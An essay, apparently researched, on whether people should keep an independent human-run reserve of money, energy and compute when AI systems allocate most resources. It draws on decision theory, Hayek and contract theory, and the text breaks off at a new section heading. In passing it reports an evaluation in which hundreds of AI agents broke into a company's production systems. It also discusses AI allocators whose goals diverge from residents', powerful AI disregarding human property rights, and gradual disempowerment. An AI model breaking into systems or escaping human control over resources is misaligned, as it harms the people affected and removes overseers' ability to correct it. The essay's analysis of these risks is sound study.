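# Should humans keep independent control of resources when AI systems allocate most of them?

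## What independent human control of resources means

AI systems already advise firms and public bodies on where to spend money, and some also carry out their own advice. They may come to direct most capital, electricity, computing power and goods. People would then have to choose between letting AI systems direct everything and keeping some resources that no AI system directs. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have started to debate this choice, though often under other names, such as redistribution or human oversight.

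In an imaginary city, AI systems draw up and carry out the annual budget of two billion euros, divide 200 megawatts of electricity among the districts, and schedule the data centre's work. They do all this better than the officials who did it before. The council must vote on a motion to keep a tenth of each resource under human direction, which comes to 200 million euros, 20 megawatts and one computer in ten. People will presumably get less out of that tenth each year than the AI systems would, but the city will have something to fall back on if the systems fail or start doing what no resident wanted. Before the councillors can weigh that loss against the protection, they have to settle what "under human direction" means, because the phrase covers at least five different arrangements.

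### Five arrangements, one of them independent

A human reserve is a set of resources that people hold and can use without the consent or help of the AI systems that allocate the rest. These are separate conditions, and a reserve meets both only if people operate it themselves. If the council can spend its 200 million without the AI systems' consent, but only through payment software they run, it still needs their help.

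A claim on income is the weakest of the five. Under this arrangement, the AI systems go on running everything and pay the council, or the residents, a tenth of the proceeds. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks schemes for sharing out wealth by how much control over capital each would give individuals in a future where AI and robots can do most human work. A universal basic income, which is regular cash from the state, came near the bottom, with only voluntary giving by the rich below it. Its recipients' only control over the machines is through voting for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms. Trammell and Ho do not think such payments must collapse, because rich countries already support many people whose labour the market values little, above all the elderly. The income may well last, but the payer can stop paying, and the money buys only what the allocator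 has chosen to produce. A reader commenting on *All Watched Over*, a 2026 essay on who should govern advanced AI, imagines an economy that puts 99% of its resources into growth and passes 1% to humans, who have no part in deciding where or how it grows.

Title is legal ownership, and it can exist without any practical power to direct the asset. Trammell and Ho rank share ownership above cash, whether a state fund or each citizen holds the shares, because shareholders vote and collect their dividends wherever the firm moves. But shareholders rarely run the firm. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes the usual bargain in company law, in which owners hand control to managers so that somebody can adapt to unexpected events. An AI can fill that role. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) formalises the problem: the delegate maximises an objective U, the welfare of the person it acts for is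 W, and the two functions may rank the same outcomes differently. A council that owns its turbines but has nobody who can start them without the AI's dispatch software has title but no independent reserve. One commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* asks why a very powerful AI that disliked the results would go on recognising human property rights. That is speculation about a system well beyond today's, but the turbine problem could arise without one.

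A veto lets people stop an allocator's decision, but it doesn't give them the means to do something else. Suppose the AI systems propose to black out one district for a night to keep the rest of the grid running, and the council refuses. If electricity really is short, the council still has a shortage and no plan for handling it. In practice, many vetoes are weaker than that. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) review the idea of "meaningful human control", which came from the debate on autonomous weapons. They hold that such control requires more than the right to operate a system, because people must also understand how it reaches its decisions and be able to intervene effectively, and someone must be answerable for the result. All of this is harder when autonomous systems act faster than people can react.

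A veto gives leverage, much as a strike does. Trammell and Ho make that comparison for the most extreme scheme in their ranking, in which each citizen owns some equipment fitted with a "kill switch" that lets the owner direct the equipment, shut it down or even destroy it. Shutting it down and destroying it are vetoes, and only the power to direct it gives people something they can use when the allocator has stopped serving them.

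For the city, the reserve that people operate themselves is a 20-megawatt plant with its own fuel, controls that do not pass through the AI's dispatch software, and a crew that has run it recently. The reserve can include plenty of machinery and ordinary software, such as a pump controller that follows fixed rules, and still be independent. It loses that independence if it relies on the systems it is supposed to do without, and such reliance is easy to overlook. For example, the council's one computer in ten is useless in a crisis if it gets its power from the part of the grid that the AI systems run.

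The council might instead buy a second AI system and let it manage the tenth. This protects against some failures of the first system, and the second may well do the job better than a crew would. But people still do not direct the resources, so the second system is only a backup. Its value as a backup depends on the risk of common-mode failure, where a single cause disables both a system and its replacement. Two AI systems can easily rely on the same cloud provider or the same underlying model. In a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October 2026, the three largest cloud and compute providers accounted for 79% of reported provider relationships, and the three largest suppliers of access to AI models for 54%. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that only a minority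 of firms had tested a plan for leaving their provider. Even using separate suppliers may not be enough. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has examined what happens when many AI agents respond to similar information, and that the Bank warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market swings. None of these sources records an actual joint failure, but the council would have to check that the second system is independent of the first.

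### What people can hold, and on what terms

Money is the easiest resource to set aside, but it depends most on others because it needs a working payment system and willing sellers. Shares are a form of title and have the same limits. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that "capital" also includes physical things such as factories and data centres, which come closer to a reserve because people can be on site and run them. Trammell and Ho mention family farms as units of production over which people could have more tangible control than over shares. Energy can mean a supply contract, which is a promise, or a generator with fuel in the tank. Stocks of grain, medicine or spare parts require the least help from others, but they run out, and some of them spoil.

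Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and running time used to train and operate AI systems, is unusual because people can use it for their own work or withhold it from those systems. An AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself, such as placing an order) cannot run without compute, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) concludes that whoever controls an agent's resources has leverage over what it does. The council's tenth of the data centre would give the city that leverage only if the AI systems needed that tenth, and they may be able to run without it.

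Any scheme must first set the size of the reserve, and a round fraction is a poor guide. Twenty megawatts may be more than the hospitals and water pumps need in an emergency, while 200 million euros may not carry the city through a bad winter. A reserve sized to needs is very different from one set as a share of the total, and the difference grows as the economy does.

Someone has to hold the resources that stay under independent human control. Trammell and Ho compare state and individual ownership of capital in general. A state fund can be cheaper to run and can vote as one large shareholder, but it puts an intermediary between citizens and the assets, which individual holdings avoid. If people received cash and bought capital for themselves, though, some would save too little or invest badly, and a few owners might gather enough to threaten everyone else. A city has the same problem on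 a small scale, since a reserve that answers only to the mayor protects residents against the AI systems but could be misused by the mayor.

The hardest choice may be when to use the reserve. People could use it every day, which keeps the crew in practice but loses the most efficiency. They could also leave it idle until some event triggers its release, but then someone must declare that the event has happened. If the council learns about failures only from reports that the AI systems write, the release depends on the same systems whose failures the reserve guards against.

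A written list of triggers is also limited by foresight, meaning how well an allocator can list possible future situations and judge the results of its choices in them. With perfect foresight, the AI systems could name in advance every occasion on which the city would want its tenth, and the council could write each one into the systems' instructions. The less foresight the systems have, the more the reserve has to cover failures that nobody listed. The councillors' foresight is limited too, which is a reason to doubt any detailed trigger they draft.

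### Four positions

Full delegation lets AI systems decide every allocation. The case for it is that AI systems will be more competent than humans. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, from AI Impacts, gives the first steps of this case, though as a warning. It argues that AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions, so people will probably give them most decisions wherever competence matters. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested, while saying he is very uncertain, that AI systems might one day give out resources to humans according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward. *All Watched Over* says this arrangement looks close to a benevolent dictatorship.

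People who favor delegation with a right to take power back accept most of the competence argument but add conditions. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, takes the model from administrative law, where legislatures delegate specific tasks to more expert agencies, courts review how the agencies reached their decisions, and some matters may stay off limits. Critics reply that competition will push people to stop using the right long before anyone abolishes it, a process some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

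A standing human reserve means that people always control some working resources themselves, however well the AI allocator performs. The argument is that a right to take power back is of little use to people who have no working resources, and that nobody can build a reserve once the failure it was meant for is under way. Trammell and Ho discuss kill switches, which come close to this position, but mainly to illustrate how far control over capital could go, and they warn of the immense risks of fitting destruction devices to critical infrastructure.

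Under shared holdings, AI systems and people each have their own resources. *How to Count AIs* discusses "A-corps", which are companies run by AI systems. These systems need their company's compute to keep running, so they have something to lose. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that some agents will represent individuals, while others will represent groups or operate independently, and discusses how to divide resources among them in a way that is fair to the people behind them.

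A person can hold one of these positions for some resources and another for others. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents at home and at work, participants judged separately how much work an AI should do and who should have authority over important decisions. A resident could, without contradiction, want the AI systems to run the power grid and the council to keep the generator.

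### How much AI systems allocate today

Real cities are a long way from the imaginary one. In 2026 Humppila, a Finnish municipality of about 2,000 people, abolished the posts of administrative director and technical director, saving about 150,000 euros. Several employees took over the technical director's duties and the mayor took over the administrative director's, with AI agents helping her on draft decisions, contracts and tender documents, according to Levi's *«Официальных полномочий нейросети не передавали»* in the Russian daily Kommersant. Newspapers reported that AI had replaced the two officials, but it received no official powers, and the mayor answers for the risks of using it. Finland's deputy parliamentary ombudsman has nonetheless opened an inquiry into which tasks the AI has and how the municipality keeps its decisions lawful, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Humppila korvasi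 kaksi johtajavirkaa tekoälyllä*. AI also has an assisting role in San José, California, a far larger city. Mint's *AI is the new intern at San Jose's City Hall* reported in 2025 that the mayor used ChatGPT to help shape a $5.6 billion budget and insisted on human checks.

One would expect AI systems to move money first in finance. In the October survey, 80% of firms used AI agents, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that these figures describe the 105 firms that answered the full survey, not the whole sector. Most of the agents support decisions that people make and execute. Lewis Silkin notes that, even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to take actions such as executing trades or initiating payments. Banks that use agents tend to set limits on them.

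Records of what AI agents do suggest that little of their work is financial, though they increasingly use tools that change things in the outside world. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Software work made up about half of the actions, and finance made up a few percent at most. One cluster consisted of cryptocurrency trades that agents placed with little supervision, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were executed, and its own model classified the actions. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026) studied 177,000 software tools that developers offer to agents. Tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of use over 16 months. Most of these tools do things like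 edit files, though some make financial transactions.

AI companies already let software ration compute without asking a person to approve each decision. Caputo points to the "routers" in consumer products such as ChatGPT, which determine how much computing power goes to a user's problem. The stakes are small so far, but he thinks they may grow if access to compute becomes an essential part of modern life.

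The FCA's *The Mills Review* forecasts a shift in finance from occasional decisions by people towards services that are "AI-enabled, continuous and delegated". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the review as placing agentic finance, where AI systems act on a customer's behalf, in 2030 and beyond. Speaking as deputy governor of the Bank of England in June 2026, Breeden said in *Agents of change* that agents would probably come to devise and execute trading strategies. She also said, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, that relying on a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic. If she is right, the first form of human control to go will be the case-by-case veto, which most of today's deployments depend on.

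## Decision theory: when a reserve is worth its cost

If people stop approving AI decisions one by one, their protection has to come from the resources they still control. Holding this reserve has a cost every year, because the AI systems would have put the resources to better use. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives a way to weigh that cost against the protection. It also describes a case in which the protection is worth nothing, and anyone arguing for a human reserve has to explain why that case doesn't apply to us.

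### An allocator that foresees everything

Suppose that the city's AI systems can list every future situation, assign each the right probability, and work out what every decision would lead to, and that their goals match the residents' exactly. Their plan is then a table with a decision for every situation: what to spend in an ordinary year, how much fuel to store, whom to call if the grid fails. "Keep 20 megawatts with a human crew and optimise everything else" is one possible plan. If it were the best one, the AI systems would adopt it without a vote, so if they choose another, that plan serves the residents better by the residents' own standard.

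The council's motion can therefore only remove plans from the list, which never improves the best plan available. The city gains nothing and, at worst, loses the extra return on a tenth of its resources. The fact that every city needs reserves does not rebut this argument, because under its assumptions the allocator would hold the right ones.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, make a similar point about a diner who must choose a menu months before ordering from it. Spare options are worth something only if the diner is unsure which dish they will want, because a diner who already knows would do just as well with a menu containing only that dish.

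Valuing control for its own sake would not give people a reason to impose a reserve on an AI allocator with exactly their goals, because the allocator would share that preference and leave them as much control as they wanted. The preference does change which plan is best. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes it in a bargaining model, in which the human payoff is (1 − c)v(x) + ck. Here x is the human share of resources, v(x) is the value of consuming that share, k is the human share of control, and c is the weight people put on control. If people had full control before AI and then lose all of it, v has to rise by at least c/(1 − c) to leave them no worse off, which is 0.25 when c = 0.2 and 1 when c = 0.5.

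The argument does not hold if the AI systems can fail, if their goals differ from the residents', or if something can happen that is not on their list. Failure is the easiest of these to quantify.

### The best size for a reserve

Suppose the city keeps a share h of its wealth in a human reserve and lets AI systems manage the rest. Each year the AI systems fail with probability p, and a failure leaves only a fraction d of what they managed. In a normal year the AI-managed part grows by a factor a. The reserve grows by a factor b either way, and b lies between d and a. Total wealth then changes by a factor of a − h(a − b) in a normal year and d + h(b − d) in a year of failure.

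The best h depends on the city's attitude to losses. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of wealth is worth the same and that no gain can make up for a chance of ending with nothing. A holder with this attitude picks the h that maximises

(1 − p) ln[a − h(a − b)] + p ln[d + h(b − d)].

At the best h, a little more reserve costs exactly as much in normal years as it adds in years of failure, once each is weighted by its probability and by how much an extra euro matters at the time:

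(1 − p)(a − b) / [a − h(a − b)] = p(b − d) / [d + h(b − d)].

Solving for h gives

h = pa/(a − b) − (1 − p)d/(b − d),

with 0 in place of any negative result and 1 in place of any result above 1.

The term pa/(a − b) is the chance of failure divided by the cost of the reserve, (a − b)/a, which is the fraction the holder gives up in a normal year on each euro it keeps back. Lo and Zhao (2026) reach the same ratio in an appendix to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* on how independent of AI people should stay. The formula then subtracts a term for the AI-managed assets that survive, since they reduce the need for a reserve. Investors know this kind of result as the Kelly formula. In the CFA Institute's derivation, an investor repeatedly stakes the same fraction of a portfolio on a bet that either wins or loses, and the human reserve corresponds to the part the investor never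 stakes.

Now some numbers, which are purely illustrative. Let AI-managed assets grow by 10% in a normal year (a = 1.10) and let the reserve merely keep its value (b = 1.00). The formula then gives these shares for the reserve:

| Chance of failure per year | Nothing survives (d = 0) | 5% survives (d = 0.05) | 10% survives (d = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 11% | about 6% | 0 |
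| 5% | 55% | 50% | about 44% |

If the city's two billion euros were an endowment, an 11% reserve would come to 220 million euros and cost 22 million in every normal year. That share is close to the tenth in the council's motion, but the match means little because the right share depends heavily on the assumptions. If a tenth of the AI-managed assets would survive a failure, the city should hold no reserve at a 1% chance of failure, but almost half of its assets at a 5% chance.

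The council can fairly easily observe two of the inputs, what the AI systems earn in normal years and what a crew would earn, but it has to choose the right crew for the comparison. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a mathematical model of switching between AI and human operation, compares switching with the best policy that people could follow by themselves, which is a stronger test than comparing it with a fixed human routine. A council that compares its AI systems with a bored crew on an old timetable will overstate a − b and make the reserve look more expensive than it is. If the true gap were 5% a year instead of 10%, the reserve's share for p = 1% and d = 0 would rise from 11% to 21%. An AI that doubled the city's wealth every year would lower the share to 2%, but no return could lower it below p so long as a failure left nothing.

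The other inputs, p and d, matter more and are much harder to know. After thirty years without a failure, a yearly chance of failure as high as 9.5% would still be consistent with the record at 95% confidence. With d = 0.10, a 9.5% chance calls for a reserve of about 94%, and a 1% chance calls for none, so even after those thirty years the council could not tell whether to keep nothing or nearly everything. The 9.5% limit also assumes that past years are representative of future ones. An unforeseen failure is of a kind that the allocator's model did not include, so there may be no past cases to count, and nobody can tell from small failures how much a large one of a new kind would destroy. Low rates also add up over time, as Shu and Wei (2026) stress in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* for AI systems that take many actions. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in fifty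 years is about 40%.

The formula also shows that a small difference in goals is enough to undo the complete-foresight argument. An allocator might want the residents to be rich, as they do, but maximise expected wealth with no special dislike of ruin. With p = 1% and d = 0, a euro under AI management is worth 1.089 euros on average after a year and a euro in the reserve is worth 1.00, so this allocator keeps no reserve, while the residents, whose utility is logarithmic, want a reserve of 11%. The allocator would keep no reserve in any other cell of the table either. People can also be more cautious than logarithmic utility implies. If the value of wealth W is −1/W, another standard assumption, the best reserve for p = 1% and d = 0.10 rises from zero to about 25%. The economist Paul Samuelson objected for decades to treating the Kelly formula as a rule for everybody, because it suits only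 people with logarithmic utility. His objection applies fully to a city whose residents disagree about how much risk to take.

Larger differences in goals are also easy to imagine. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) speculates that allocators will focus on visible crises and neglect prevention, and proposes constitutionally protected budgets in response.

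### When nobody can list what might happen

So far the council has known what could go wrong and lacked only good estimates. But people often don't even know what could go wrong. Economists have two ideas for this situation, and they build on each other.

The older idea is preference for flexibility. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose today among sets of options, from which they will pick a single option later. Such a person has a preference for flexibility if every set is at least as good to them as any smaller set inside it. Kreps showed that anyone whose choices among sets meet a few weak conditions behaves as if they had a list of possible future tastes, and scored each set x by

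V(x) = Σ max U(b, s),

where the sum runs over the situations s on the list and the maximum is over the options b in the set. In words, the person imagines picking the best available option in each situation and adds up the results.

In an invented example, the council considers two possible emergencies. In a flood, using its 20 megawatts for pumping is worth 10 and using them for heating is worth 3. In a cold spell, pumping is worth 2 and heating 9. Committing the plant to pumping now scores 10 + 2 = 12 across the two emergencies, and committing it to heating scores 3 + 9 = 12. Keeping both uses open scores 10 + 9 = 19, because the council can pump in the flood and heat in the cold spell. If a flood were the only possibility, keeping both uses open would add nothing, since it would score 10, the same as committing to pumping.

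Both emergencies in this example are on the council's list. In their survey *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) discuss events that are on nobody's list. They define an unforeseen contingency as a possibility that a person does not think of when choosing, as distinct from an event that the person has considered and given zero probability. One way to tell the two apart is to tell the person that the event might or might not happen. This remark contains no information, so it does not affect someone who had ruled the event out, but it may change the decision of someone who had never thought of it.

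In their example, a basketball fan can go through every pair of teams in the league and notice which results he doesn't know. If it has never occurred to him that the league might add a team in Toulouse, he doesn't know whether it will, and he doesn't notice that he doesn't know. Dekel and colleagues show that standard models cannot represent this state of mind, because the models use the same list of situations for how the world might be and for how the person thinks it might be.

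The survey describes a person who can spend money on an umbrella, save it, or invest it in Haiti, and who thinks only about whether it will rain. The umbrella is worth 5 or 6 depending on the weather. Investing is worth 10 unless there is a revolution, in which case it is worth −100. Because this person never considers a revolution, they see a safe 10 and invest. The economist Paolo Ghirardato proposed a rule for a more careful person, who accepts that investing may turn out to be worth −100 or 10 for reasons they cannot name, and puts some weight w on the worse outcome. Investing then scores 10 − 110w. With a 50% chance of rain, the umbrella scores 5.5, so it beats investing once w passes about 4%.

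Nothing in this person's experience determines w. It plays the same role as p in the reserve formula, and the decision depends on it, but there is no record of failures from which to estimate it. A stricter rule would avoid the need for a weight by judging every choice by its worst case. This wouldn't help the council, because AI-managed assets always do worse than the reserve in the worst case. A council that followed the rule would put everything into the reserve, however remote the danger.

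The theory therefore supports keeping some flexibility but does not determine how much. People who know that their list of future situations is incomplete should not commit themselves now to every future action. Kreps, in later work that the survey quotes, says they will want to keep "some ability to adapt to those events". In his original model, the same choices fit several quite different lists, so nobody can infer from a person's choices how uncertain that person is. Dekel and colleagues fixed this by letting people choose among sets of lotteries, which makes the list essentially unique and its length a measure of uncertainty about the future. They leave open whether the person they describe still faces anything unforeseen or has merely replaced unknown events with known ways of being better or worse off.

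They also dropped the assumption that more options never hurt. A person may fear temptation, or may gain from being unable to back out. More options can hurt the city too, because the council can spend an unrestricted reserve on the wrong thing before an election.

These results are relevant to AI allocators too. Kochov (2011), in *A Definition of Unforeseen Contingencies*, proves that if preferences are recursive, meaning that the value of a plan today builds on its value tomorrow, then all contingencies are foreseen. An allocator that plans this way can prepare for any bad event on its list, but it will act as if the list were complete. Kochov's alternative lets the set of foreseen events grow with experience. Ahn and Sarver provide a way to check an allocator's record by working out when the options a person kept open match the person's later choices, and when the person had completely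 overlooked situations that then arose. If the city repeatedly needed options that its AI systems had closed off, their list was too short. However, the check works only after the event, and a city may not get many chances to run it.

Even if an allocator has foreseen every contingency, it may not be possible to give it instructions for all of them. Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2002), in *Unforeseen contingencies*, model events whose probabilities and consequences people understand, but which cannot be described without leaving out something important. The council could therefore see a problem coming and still fail to write a rule for it, so it matters who holds the residual control right, the right to decide in cases that no rule covers.

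### Would a far-sighted AI hold the better reserve?

An advocate of full delegation can accept all of this. An AI system good enough to run the city could allow for gaps in its own list by keeping fuel in the tanks, cash at the bank and spare capacity in the data centre. It would probably place these reserves better than a committee would, and it could hold them more cheaply by letting idle machines run unimportant jobs until somebody needed them. The advocate can therefore ask why people, rather than the AI system, should hold the reserves.

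A reserve is worth having only if it works when the main system fails, so it should be judged by its reliability then rather than in ordinary times. Suppose a city's AI-run reserve almost never fails by itself, but half of the main system's failures disable it too because both run on the same model, data or cloud (a common-mode failure). Suppose a human-run reserve is worse in every ordinary respect and fails 15% of the time, through a flat battery or a crew out of practice, but these failures are unrelated to the state of the AI. When the main system fails, the AI-run reserve works 50% of the time and the human-run reserve 85% of the time. If the main system has a 1% chance of failing each year, the city loses both on average once in 200 years with the AI-run reserve and about once in 670 years with the human-run one.

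A human-run reserve protects the city better than an AI-run one, but it gives up returns. Suppose the city keeps a tenth of its wealth in reserve, 5% of AI-managed assets survive a failure, and, in the AI's favour, the AI-run reserve earns the full 10% a year. The human-run reserve earns nothing and is lost entirely if it fails. On these assumptions, a city with logarithmic utility does better with the human-run reserve only if the main system's yearly chance of failure is above roughly 2.7%. At 1%, the AI-run reserve is better even though it tends to fail when the main system does, because it gives up no returns in the other 99 years. Keeping people as a backup is therefore worthwhile only if failures are both common-mode and reasonably likely, or if the city fears ruin more than logarithmic utility implies.

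Nobody has measured how often an AI allocator and an AI-run reserve would fail together, but there are reasons to think it could be often. Lo and Zhao point out that copies of one AI system may share weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves), training infrastructure and computing resources, so one shock can hit all of them. They mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That proportion is at best a rough guide to how often an allocator and its reserve would fail together, since all the agents were in the same evaluation and none was meant to back up another.

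A designer can also lower the 50% rate of joint failure. The city could buy its reserve system from a different supplier, train it on different data, and give it its own power and a simple rule-based controller. If joint failures fell below 15% of the main system's failures, the AI-run reserve would give better protection than the human-run one, as well as a better return. A human crew that learned the job from the AI's manuals is not really independent. The reserve's independence depends on how many causes can make both systems fail, and human control is only one way to reduce that number.

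Diversity of this kind helps against breakdowns, but it helps less if the allocator's goals are the problem, because a reserve the allocator controls will serve those goals too. Lo and Zhao identify a more surprising drawback of reserves held by AI. In their mathematical model, AI systems compete for resources and sometimes fail together, and people help to restore them. If people mainly restore the systems that have served them well, serving people works as insurance, and selection favours systems that do it, whether or not they intend it as insurance. An AI that can restore itself needs this insurance less. Once AI systems can restore themselves well enough relative to the help people can provide, selection favours no helpful behaviour at all, even if people judge perfectly which systems deserve help. By this reasoning, giving the AI control of its own fuel and spare computers makes the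 city safer against outages but weakens one of the pressures that keep its AI systems useful to it. The model includes only two kinds of behaviour and uses no data, so its result is a reason to watch for the effect more than evidence of it.

### Hayek's argument and what AI does to it

The analysis above treats people only as a backup. An older argument is that people should also control resources in normal times, because they know things that no central allocator can know. If this is right, *a* is lower than it looks, and a human-held share may be worth keeping even if it is never needed as a backup.

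The argument comes from a dispute over socialism. In the 1920s the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership of the means of production there would be no real market prices for capital goods, and that planners could not allocate resources efficiently without them. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when it saw a shortage and lowering it when it saw a surplus. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 with *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He thought Lange had assumed away the main difficulty, which is that no one person ever has all the facts a planner would need. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) sums up his reasons: this knowledge is scattered among many people, is specific to particular situations, and often changes too quickly for anyone to collect and use it centrally. For example, a shopkeeper's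 knowledge that a lorry is going home half empty today is useless tomorrow.

Faster computers do not solve the problem of knowledge. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which is sympathetic to planning, says that even planning's opponents now accept that computation should be no obstacle. But it concedes that the argument from knowledge is "still very valid", because a planner would not know what to compute. Simulations have trouble posing this problem. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares central planning with arrangements that have many decision centres, and acknowledges that its experiment does not yet give them the same discovery problem to solve.

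*Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) gives Hayek some formal support. It measures how much information people must exchange to reach an efficient allocation, comparing a planner who receives one message from each person, all at the same time, with a market in which messages go back and forth. In some situations, interaction reduces the amount of information exponentially, so a market can solve a problem that is infeasible for the planner. This is a strong argument against planning by questionnaire, but a much weaker one against an AI system that talks to every resident every day, because such a system also interacts.

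Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give the fullest account of what advanced AI would change. They model a headquarters and several local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés, and ask who should own the ovens. Ownership matters because it affects how much effort each side puts in. The result depends on two numbers. λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get alone. With two managers, central ownership is certain to be better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. When α = 0.2, that condition requires coordination to raise the return on effort by more than 60%.

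They then add Hayek's point about local knowledge. If a café is worth nothing without what its manager knows about the neighbourhood, and the manager cannot pass that knowledge on, headquarters gains nothing from owning the ovens. The manager also tries less hard without owning them. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the gains from coordination might have been.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this conclusion in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that headquarters can use, as when a retailer's sales records let head office predict what a shopkeeper used to know. It also lets headquarters handle more information at once. If headquarters can process only K of its N local businesses, the condition for central ownership becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With ten cafés and α = 0.2, λ must be above about 2.5 if headquarters can follow five of them,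 but only above about 1.2 if it can follow all ten. The condition is sufficient, so centralisation may be worthwhile even when λ is lower. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early signs of all three. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields had a computer system that decided when each shop should bake. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But most of that rise came before modern AI and has other possible causes, such as mergers, so it shows that concentration can accompany information technology but is weak evidence of what AI will do.

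Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why decisions may stay local. Machine learning does well on common cases but can fail on rare ones, where people still do better. Signals take time to travel. One from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to reach a rover on Mars, so the rover has to act by itself. Contracts between machines would remain incomplete, because nobody can specify every contingency in advance. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent periods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think most of these exceptions will shrink as AI improves. It would be rash to justify a permanent reserve by any one of them, because many predicted limits on AI have already been overcome.

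Delay and turbulence are also reasons for local control, but the local controller need not be human. An AI inside the power plant would not have to wait for signals from the data centre, and it could have sensors in every pipe. The exceptions that matter to the council are those where people know something that no sensor can detect. These are most likely to be rare cases, which are also the cases where a reserve has to prove useful. An engineer who remembers which pump jammed in the last flood would be very valuable in the next one. But she could give the AI that information in advance, and a well-run city would already have collected it.

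She cannot pass on what she hasn't found out yet. Hayek objected to Lange partly because people discover what they know and want by acting on it. The diner who is unsure about dinner is in the same position. An AI system could hold every fact the residents have recorded and still lack information about what they would choose to save in a new kind of emergency, because the residents don't know themselves. It could ask them at the time, which would often be enough. A separate plant and crew become necessary when the question or the answer has to pass through the system that has just failed.

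## Contract theory: who should decide what the instructions did not foresee

The council's instructions to its AI systems won't cover every situation, and someone has to decide what happens in the rest. Companies have the same problem with their suppliers and managers, and economists have studied it since the 1980s under the name of incomplete contracts. They argue that ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contract left open. The theory supports keeping the power plant in human hands only under certain conditions, one of which is that people can manage without whoever runs the plant.

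### What an owner gets to decide

A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why real contracts are incomplete. The parties may fail to think of a situation, or may decide that a clause for it would cost too much to draft. A court may be unable to verify that the situation has occurred. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since it does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

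*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. It defines ownership as holding the residual rights. In its simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If new information makes another print run profitable and the contract doesn't mention one, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

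In their model, the extra copies get printed whoever owns the press, because both sides can see the profit and can bargain at no cost. Ownership changes how they split the gain, and the split they expect affects how much each spends beforehand. Suppose the council could spend 6 million euros on adapting its water pumps to an AI supplier's control system, and that this would save 10 million. If the supplier owned the controls and could later bargain for half of the saving, the council would keep only 5 million, less than it spent, so it would not adapt the pumps. Economists call this the hold-up problem. If the council owned the controls, it would keep the whole 10 million and adapt them.

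Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), illustrates the remedy and its drawback with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. No contract can name every impurity in the coal that might one day matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter, and the mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal because the plant has no cheap alternative. If the plant had bought the mine in advance, it could order the manager to dig cleaner coal and replace her if she refused. But the manager, like the café managers in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, would then have less reason to look for improvements, because the plant could take part of the gain. The asset should therefore go to the side whose effort matters more, counting only effort that a contract cannot specify.

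This argument does not favour people as such. If the AI's decisions on matters the instructions did not foresee do more for the city than the council's, then by the same reasoning the AI should own the plant, and an advocate of full delegation could cite Grossman and Hart.

Economists also dispute the theory's foundations. According to an article on VoxEU, nearly all of Hart's recent work leaves out residual control rights because of an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. They argued, roughly, that parties who can foresee their possible gains and losses can write a contract that covers events they cannot describe. This is a serious problem for a theory of ordinary firms, but a weaker objection to a human reserve, which exists partly for failures whose costs nobody foresaw either.

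### When the contract is a reward function

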